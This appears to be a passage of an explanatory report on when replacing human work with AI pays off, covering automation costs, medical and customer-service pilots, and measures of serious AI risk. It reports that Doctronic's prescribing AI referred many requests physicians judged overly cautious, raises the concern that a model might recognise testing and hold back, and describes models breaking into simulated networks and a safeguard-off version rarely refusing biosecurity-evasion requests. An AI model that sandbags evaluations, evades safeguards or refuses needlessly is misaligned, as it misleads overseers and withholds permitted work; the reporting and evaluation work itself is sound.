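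The data cover 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. In late 2023, 3,778 people familiar with the jobs answered a survey about how often workers make mistakes. GPT-4o estimated how many decisions each task involves and how many possible answers each decision has, and five researchers checked its estimates. The table shows what would happen to the pay for the visual part of these tasks.

| Who shares one system | Full automation | Partial automation | Left to people |
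|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

At single firms, about 11% of this work is worth automating, most of it partially. If one service supplied a whole industry group, the share would rise to 96.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their figures support this only where each firm builds its own system, because nearly all the accuracy is worth buying when firms share the cost.

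Some work stays shared between people and AI even when a system is deployed across an entire industry. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, such as telling apart about 260 kinds of animal, and the model automates less than half of that work, and only partially. Airport security screeners spend 24% of their time on visual tasks with few possible answers, and the model fully automates almost all of that work.

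The two studies also have different results for single firms. The first found that work accounting for 23% of the pay was worth automating fully, and the second found 2.4%, although the studies cover nearly the same tasks and share several authors. The second counts only the visual part of each task, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Neither number is a sound basis for a decision without the cost assumptions behind it.

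Shared services may also spread slowly. The 2024 study found that a single national system for each task would make it worthwhile to automate vision tasks accounting for 88% of the pay for such tasks, but it gave reasons to doubt that any provider would reach most of the market. Software sales teams may close as few as 20% of their deals with large firms, and firms may refuse to share the data a provider needs. The Brookings article adds that the 88% figure depends on competitive prices, and predicts that some of these services will become natural monopolies. A monopoly provider could keep much of the saving.

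### Do the vision estimates apply to general models?

A company that uses a general model doesn't have to train its own. The developer has already paid for the training and spreads the cost over all its customers, so the company's situation is closer to the table's second row than to its first.

Svanberg and colleagues anticipated this but expected specialised systems to survive. They gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and argued that no developer of general models would have enough pictures of those parts to train on. This objection is weaker now because the manufacturer can give a general model its catalogue along with the photo, though it would have to test how well that works. Li and colleagues exclude very large models, remarking that these would easily reach full automation on tasks of ordinary complexity.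 The largest model in their experiments had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than a current general model has. Their 11% is therefore a poor forecast for work that a general model can do without special training.

The engineering cost is more likely to carry over. In the bare-bones version, the firm spends nothing on data or computing, much as if it were using a free general model. Yet vision tasks accounting for half of the pay for such work still weren't worth automating, because too few people at each firm did each task. For some tasks, even a system that cost $1,000 in total wouldn't pay for itself. Coding agents may greatly reduce the engineering cost by doing the integration work, and small firms would gain the most. For automation to pay off in the case of the five bakers, the total five-year cost would have to fall below $65,000.

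### What one correct answer costs

With a general model, a company buys accuracy by choosing a model and a scaffold and deciding how much reasoning to pay for. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose comparing these choices by the expected cost of one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that an attempt succeeds

An agent that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass (expected cost per success) of $2. For each problem, the researchers compare the models' cost-of-pass with a human expert's fee and take the cheapest option. The best model depends heavily on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On competition mathematics, the small model failed so often that the expected cost was $15.33 per problem, mostly for the expert,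 compared with $2.03 with o3-mini. These models are old, but a company can repeat the calculation with current ones.

Cost-of-pass assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success and that someone can recognise a correct answer for free. If an agent always fails on the same problems, retrying them adds cost without producing a correct answer. If human checking costs $5 per attempt, the agent above costs $22 per accepted result, almost all of it for checking. The full cost per accepted result also includes the cost of errors that the check misses and a share of the set-up cost.

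Another way to compare agents is to plot accuracy against cost. An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for this comparison, using 164 short programming problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On a typical benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

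According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one agent cost $1,577 to run on a benchmark of 300 web tasks and had 40% accuracy, while another cost $171 and had 42%. That is about $13 per completed task for the first and $1.36 for the second. The agents used different models and different scaffolds, so we can't tell from this comparison which caused the difference. Hugging Face also reports a test by Exgentic that found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks, and attributes much of it to the scaffold. A spread that large is enough to reverse a decision about replacement, since the AI in the invoice example would cost more than the clerk if each run cost 33 times as much.

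Frontiers can look more precise than the data justify. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, re-analysed the leaderboard's records and found that 27 of 35 steps along the frontiers were too small to distinguish from luck. In software repair, the most accurate run cost $170.78 for 48 tasks. A run costing $34.16 solved seven fewer, but that difference was not statistically clear. Some published costs were also wrong. One run that cost about $42 was listed at $489 because the original calculation mishandled the discount for text the model had already processed.

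Choosing the cheaper agent could still be a mistake. The other agent costs $2.85 more per task, but if its lead is real, it is worth the extra money whenever each additional repaired fault saves more than $19.50 of a developer's time, which is only a few minutes' work at many companies. A frontier that counts only computing costs leaves out this saving, so it can make the more expensive agent look like a poor choice when it is worth buying.

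Testing costs money, and repeated runs multiply the cost. Hugging Face calculates that running every task in the leaderboard's original evaluation eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. A company can spend much less if it only needs to pick an agent. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a method that gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. On software repair, the method usually found an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best, for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The saving is smaller when the company doesn't know in advance what each task will cost to run, as is usual.

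### GDPval's sum for trying, reviewing and redoing

OpenAI's GDPval paper includes a calculation that adds the reviewer. On its 220 public tasks, an expert's work costs $361 on average, and reviewing a model's result takes 109 minutes and costs $86. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who runs the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

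M + R + (1 − w)·H

M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of the expert's own work, and w is the share of results the expert accepts. If the expert keeps running the model until they accept a result, the cost is (M + R)/w instead. The table applies both formulas to the average figures.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o (w = 12.5%) | GPT-5 (w = 39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model once, with no review | $0.07 | $0.76 |
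| One try, then redo if necessary | $402 | $307 |
| Repeat until a result is good enough | $689 | $222 |
| Expert alone | $361 | $361 |

Without counting review, GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than the expert. When the expert reviews one attempt and does the task if the result is unacceptable, GPT-5 is only 1.18 times cheaper, and GPT-4o costs more than not using AI. Trying a model once saves money only if the expert accepts more than about 24% of results. Even if every result were acceptable, the review would still cost $86, so an employer could save at most about three quarters of the expert's cost.

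The calculation is strict in one respect, because w counts only results that graders preferred to the professional's. Other experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing results bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest were usable. An employer who would accept anything usable could therefore keep at least 82% of GPT-5's results, which would lower the cost to about $150 per task.

The cost estimate is also generous because it leaves out integration and assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result. Experts rated about 3% of the losing results, or just under 2% of all results, as catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If reviewers missed one in five of these mistakes, an average loss of about $57,000 per missed mistake would cancel the saving, even at the looser standard. In some occupations, such a mistake could easily cost more.

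### Falling prices and rising spending

The price of a fixed level of performance is falling, and some people argue that it is falling too fast for cost to limit replacement for long. Estimates of the speed vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices for the leading models fell five- to tenfold each year, while Zhu's 2026 estimate amounts to prices roughly halving. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

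But companies don't keep buying the same performance. GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much per GDPval task as GPT-4o. Even the running cost per preferred result rose, from $0.56 to $1.95. The total cost still fell by almost $100 per task, because the expert had to redo less work. Testers on the Remote Labor Index raised the spending limit per project fivefold for Claude Fable 5, which suggests they expected the best results to take more computing. On six of the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

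Whether cheaper models make replacement worthwhile depends on how much of the total cost comes from running them. If Fable 5 used its full limit of $150 on every freelance project and clients accepted 15.8% of the results, each accepted result would cost about $950 in computing, while the median project had cost its client $200. A tenfold fall in price would reduce the $950 to about $95. On GDPval, though, free computing would lower the cost of one reviewed try with GPT-5 only from $307 to $306, while cutting the review time by a third would save $29.

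Better models can also reduce the cost of checking, but the saving depends on the model's behaviour and the reviewers' pay, and a lower price per token doesn't guarantee it.

Integration costs don't necessarily fall with the price of computing. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that if the total cost of vision systems halved every year, tasks accounting for half of the pay for vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If the cost fell by only 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. They expected computing to get cheaper more predictably than data and engineering, and whichever cost fell slowest to limit how quickly automation spread. Free computing would save the bakery at most $240 a year. A ready-made camera service at $1,000 a month would leave it $2,400 a year better off, provided that nobody had to check the camera's output.

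## What happened when institutions handed over a step?

The savings from the bakery's camera are estimates, but some organisations have handed steps to AI and published results. Swedish breast screening staff stopped reading most scans twice, Utah let AI systems issue prescriptions, and the payments company Klarna gave most of its customer chats to a chatbot. These cases differ most in how well anyone could tell whether the handover worked.

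### Fewer second readings in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), but two readers still miss many cancers. German screening, which also uses double reading, found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk or intermediate-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan. The software therefore replaced the second reader on most scans, and it also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

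The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers decided in advance that they had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI than without it.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
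| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement narrowly met the 20% standard. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The rise in cancers found at screening was statistically significant overall and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. That is reassuring because some in-situ cancers would never have harmed the patient.

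Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. That means about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, so roughly 120 scans had a second reader. At $10 a reading, a screening programme could pay up to $8.80 per woman for the software and still break even. The saving in working hours could be smaller than 44%, since scans the software flags may take longer to read. False alarms were no more common with the smaller workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 women.

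This is unusually good evidence for handing over a step. The researchers chose at random which women had the AI-supported reading, and followed them long enough to count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. But they tested the sorting and the help with detection together, and the help with detection may account for much of the gain. A hospital that bought only the sorting therefore couldn't count on finding 80.5% of cancers.

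### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time while it gathers evidence. In its prescribing pilots, the step handed over is a physician's decision to issue or renew a prescription.

Nolla Health's app, launched in October 2026, prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The AI can choose only from a short list of approved treatments. It must block or pass to a physician anyone who is pregnant, has severe acne or meets another "hard stop" condition. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of how the checking changes:

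| Stage | Patients | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same checks. Becker's Hospital Review and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) report that one physician does the checks in the first stage and that the checks in the last stage use weekly samples. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

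The app's introductory price is $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour and a review takes two minutes, the two reviews in stage 1 cost $10 per prescription. In stage 3, reviewing one prescription in ten costs an average of 50 cents per prescription. Nolla's savings therefore probably depend on reaching the stages with less checking.

### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors at all in the first 100 cases. If a share p of the AI's prescriptions is wrong, the chance of n correct ones in a row is

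(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 3%, all 100 cases in a sample would be correct about 5% of the time. A sample of 100 with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An error rate of 0.6% may be fine for acne cream, where most errors would cause a rash or do nothing, but it would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart. No pilot of this size could show that errors with such a drug are rare enough.

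The table also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice 70%, finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. Utah requires only 95% agreement, so Nolla can pass even if physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%.

The cases also have to come from the same system. If the company changes the AI after stage 1, the first 100 cases are weak evidence about the new version, and the count should start again. Easy cases also prove little about hard ones. Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs, had this problem. Doctronic could originally ask to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications.

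In stage 3, errors can go undetected for some time. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 35% of the time. The reviews of side effects will catch some of these errors, but a treatment that doesn't work may never be noticed.

### Is agreement with physicians a good standard?

Doctronic's pilot has been running longer than Nolla's and has more published results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when physicians still checked every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the AI's referrals, or nearly 9% of all requests, overly cautious.

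The state's summary also reports that either the first or a second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure favors the AI, because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had declined to approve. A second review of the approved renewals would probably have found some that the first physician should have questioned. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

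According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible comparison, since no physician would score 100% either. But the American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a letter to the state's medical board that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. Two physicians can agree on a renewal and both overlook a worsening condition. Unlike the Swedish researchers, they would not find out unless someone followed the patient afterwards.

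The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. In its own analyses, Doctronic used a published scale and rated its AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of those measurements were due in later phases. So the pilot had shown that the AI usually proposed what a physician would accept, but not whether more patients kept taking their medicine or whether the clinics saved time.

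In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, pointing out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones, in which that physician can no longer stop a mistake.

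A human physician remains responsible after the step is handed over. Every prescription is still issued under that physician's licence, though in the last stage the physician may never have seen the case. Draft legislation from November, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first of Nolla's three stages includes meaningful review. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider, so the business that decides how much checking to pay for would bear more of the loss from missed errors.

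### Klarna's chatbot and the return of human agents

No regulator set stages for Klarna's handover of customer service chats to an AI assistant. In February 2024, the Swedish company announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. It also reported that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were finishing in under two minutes instead of eleven. The company expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year. Most of the human agents worked for outside contractors, so the cuts hardly showed up as layoffs at Klarna.

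Klarna handed over the step of answering customers' chats, and it both set the standard and measured the results. The drop in its figures from eleven minutes to two doesn't measure saved labour. Seven hundred agents working 160 hours a month would have about three minutes for each of 2.3 million chats, so the eleven minutes must be mostly the customer's waiting time, or time an agent spent on several chats at once.

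The satisfaction scores have a different weakness. If the assistant handles simple questions about payment dates and people handle disputed charges, equal scores don't mean equal quality. A fair test would take similar questions and randomly assign each to the assistant or a person, as the Swedish researchers did with scans.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. He said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service and that quality had suffered. The hiring began with a small pilot in which agents worked remotely and chose their hours.

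Klarna kept using the chatbot, though. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had changed course on which conversations people should still handle, and headlines about the company giving up on AI overstated the change.

The replacement condition helps explain how the early figures could look so good. A $40 million gain spread over about 28 million chats a year is less than $1.50 per chat. If a badly handled chat costs $50 in lost business, three more bad chats per hundred would cancel the gain. Few of those customers would complain in the first month, and some would use another payment service the next time they shopped.

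### Twenty steps in a row

Each of these institutions handed over one kind of decision. A company that automates a whole workflow also has to consider how errors build up. If every step must be right and errors at different steps are unrelated, the chance of handling a case correctly is the product of the steps' success rates.

| Success at each step | Cases with all 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
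| 99% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

So a 20-step workflow may not be good enough to hand over, even if each step looks good enough on its own. The Princeton reliability study's distinction between average success and consistency also matters, because errors are often related.

If the same difficult 5% of cases fail at every step, 95% are completed correctly instead of 36%, but if each step fails on a different 5%, none are. A company that tests its steps separately can't tell how much the failures overlap, so it has to run whole cases from start to finish. Clustered failures are also easier to manage, because a rule can send the difficult cases to a person at the start. Doctronic's AI does something similar when it passes on 28% of requests.

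Errors can also depend on earlier errors. If an agent records the wrong supplier, every later step may work perfectly on the wrong account. Those later steps make the case harder to correct, but they don't lower the share of cases with no errors, because the case had already failed.

Checks between steps help a great deal. If a check catches and repairs nine in ten errors at each step, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the share of correct cases after 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. This assumes the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the AI, which is often too optimistic.

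*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how a check can lose its independence. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI support. After discussing the difficult scans, they caught 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 additional ones. They also correctly cleared 86% of the women without cancer when using AI, compared with 67% without it.

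These results don't contradict the Swedish trial, because the AI was calibrated for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and not for a collection in which half the women had cancer. But the results show that a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion may give up a correct opinion of their own.

One way to keep the judgments separate is to hide the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This worked better than conventional reading, but it saved no readings because the AI was added to the two radiologists. A hospital can use AI to catch more errors or to employ fewer readers, but the same design won't always do both.

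### Redesigning the workflow

If an organisation can combine the 20 steps into five, each with 95% success, 77% of cases come through correctly instead of 36%. Nolla replaces the appointment, the examination and the written prescription with one session of 10 to 15 minutes on a phone. The Swedish researchers kept the radiologists but changed how many read each scan.

Redesign is easiest for an organisation that controls the whole workflow and handles enough cases to cover the cost of changing it. A new company like Nolla has no old routine to dismantle, but its redesign does not extend to the pharmacy. Utah designs its refill pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, and pharmacists can still refer an AI-generated refill to a physician. A hospital with thousands of staff may only be able to replace one step in a year, even if a new workflow would be better.

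### When automation makes the remaining step worth more

Multiplication can also work in a person's favour. In *O-Ring Automation* (2025), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model production in which the quality of the result is found by multiplying together the quality of every task. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, even though the shuttle's other parts worked. A worker in the model divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend longer on the others and do them better.

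Suppose a job has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the week the worker spends on it. A machine can do any of them at a quality of 0.5. A week's output would be worth $43,200 if every task had a quality of 1, and each machine costs $4,000 a week.

| Tasks automated | Quality of the result | Value of output | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ | $1,600 | $1,600 |
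| One | 0.5 × ½ × ½ | $5,400 | $1,400 |
| Two | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | $10,800 | $2,800 |
| All three | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | $5,400 | −$6,600 |

Automating one task earns less than automating none, but automating two earns more. A company that tested one machine at a time would therefore reject a change worth making. Automating the third task as well would be a mistake, because the machine does it half as well as a worker who spends the whole week on it.

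The most the company could afford to pay the worker rises from $1,600 a week to $2,800. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores, which add tasks up, overstate how many workers AI will displace. But the company may keep the extra money, and higher pay for whoever does the last step wouldn't help the young workers whose employment has fallen in exposed occupations.

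The model suits work in which one weak part spoils the whole, such as a legal case or a surgical operation. It fits Klarna's chats less well, because a bad answer to one customer doesn't affect the answer to the next. It also assumes that the worker spends the time she saves on her remaining tasks. If the company cuts her hours instead, quality doesn't rise.

In this example, better machines help the worker at first but later hurt her. If their quality increases from 0.5 to 0.8, the most the company would pay to keep her on the last task rises to about $9,500 a week, because her work now completes a much more valuable product. Once the machines match her best work, that maximum falls to $4,000, the price of the machine that would replace her.

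## Which measure gives earlier warning of serious harm?

A company that hands a step to AI too early can usually take it back, as Klarna did with some of its customer chats. Other harms from AI are much harder to undo. Criminals could use it to break into networks, it could speed up AI research faster than people can check the results, and institutions could lose their reasons to serve people whose work they no longer need. Governments and developers want a measure that changes early enough for them to act. The best performance a system can reach is usually that measure for break-ins, but for people's loss of influence over institutions, the right measure is much closer to whether AI can replace their work.

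### One success is enough for an attacker

An accounts department would never use an agent that fails 99 times in 100, because staff would have to check all its work and the company would bear the losses from its mistakes. A criminal might use one, because 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The criminal has little checking to do, since a successful break-in is easy to recognise, and someone else bears the loss if an attempt crashes a hospital's computers.

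Unreliable attacks are less useful when someone is watching the network. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts would get in before being shut out 9% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that succeeds in 30%. But criminals who don't care which company they rob can move on to another, so the unreliable agent is still dangerous to companies as a group.

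OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do at its best. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. The definition sets no minimum success rate or maximum cost.

### Twelve break-ins in twelve runs

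The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished, so counting steps gave some warning before any attack had succeeded.

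AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
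| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate under the same conditions above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Those conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Real companies with good monitoring would be harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the earlier Astra model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite.

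GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into this network, while GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it finished, for a few hundred dollars. The usual case for peak testing depends on there being a period when a system can do something only rarely or at great expense, and there was no such period on this network. A test that required cheap, reliable break-ins would have given warning just as early as one that required a single success. The useful warning came eight months earlier, from the easier network, so using a series of increasingly difficult targets probably matters more than choosing between pass@k and pass^k.

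### When ordinary criminals can use it

Few criminals use the strongest model with its safeguards off. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that AI favoured attackers, but that attacks had not yet risen in line with the record number of security updates. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to freely available hacking software, cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

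The first harm came from cheap models doing familiar things, which a replacement measure tracks well. A test of the strongest closed model indicates what cheap ones may do later. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten. If that lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, a downloadable model could match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming that open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so this range is useful for planning but is not a forecast. On that schedule, a hospital's security staff would have only a few months to prepare.

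Evaluators can also test people and AI together to assess misuse risk. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, which would avoid false alarms about things the user could already do with a search engine. This method is most informative when the user has to do much of the work, as in a laboratory. When a model breaks into a network without help, the user's skill hardly matters, so the model's score when tested alone is already a good estimate of what it adds for a beginner.

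*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, although the hardest ones still do. A low score may also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this concern about a slight fall in OpenAI's biology results, because OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated. Nobody has shown that it held back on these tests.

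Evaluators also need to know how much of a model's ability users can access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of one model with different safeguards. With its outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The version with every safeguard on had refused every request, so testing only the public product would have missed the weakness.

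### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike a break-in, which harms a specific victim at a specific time, faster AI research may do harm only indirectly, by producing dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them. Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for this risk, and most compare AI with research staff instead of setting a test score.

ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes OpenAI's explanation of its High level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it helps the company's researchers as much as hiring "an additional, highly capable research engineer" for each of them would have done in 2024. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set stricter tests in their 2025 versions. Developers revise these documents often.

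| Developer | Threshold | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as an extra research engineer for every researcher | Assistance |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Replacement |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Can fully automate the work of a team improving AI algorithms, at a comparable total cost | Replacement, including cost |

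Thresholds for full automation can warn too late. If AI takes over a share s of a researcher's working time and does that part almost instantly, the remaining work goes

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. At 50% research would go twice as fast, and at 80% five times, but the researcher would still have a job and a test for full automation would still show a failure. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments need computing time and someone has to check the results. Even so, most of the danger could arrive before the threshold did.

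OpenAI's wording should give earlier warning of such a change, but it is harder to apply. No group of OpenAI researchers still works as it did in 2024, so there is no comparison group, and the rating depends on the company's judgment of its own staff's output. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High level and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. In the same month, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. Both findings can be right, because an assistant can save researchers a great deal of time without producing anything they would publish unchanged. A regulator relying only on Epoch's test would have had no warning in November.

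The public may also learn late that a model has reached the High level. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released outside the company that meets this level. A stronger model could have met it earlier in internal use, where it would speed up research.

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives an early and a late sign that a model has reached its Critical level. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because the late sign measures the acceleration itself, it would appear only after several generations of models had been built.

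### Picking proposals and designing experiments

To judge whether AI could take over research, an evaluator has to look at more than code, because researchers also decide what is worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

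The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues had to estimate the human figure because few people had scored both proposals in every pair. For each proposal, they took a score at random from one of the researchers in the other discussion pair, then counted how often the same proposal came out ahead. Agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs for which another researcher had scored both.

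Random guessing would agree half the time, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 60% is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any skill at this. It scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suggest that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

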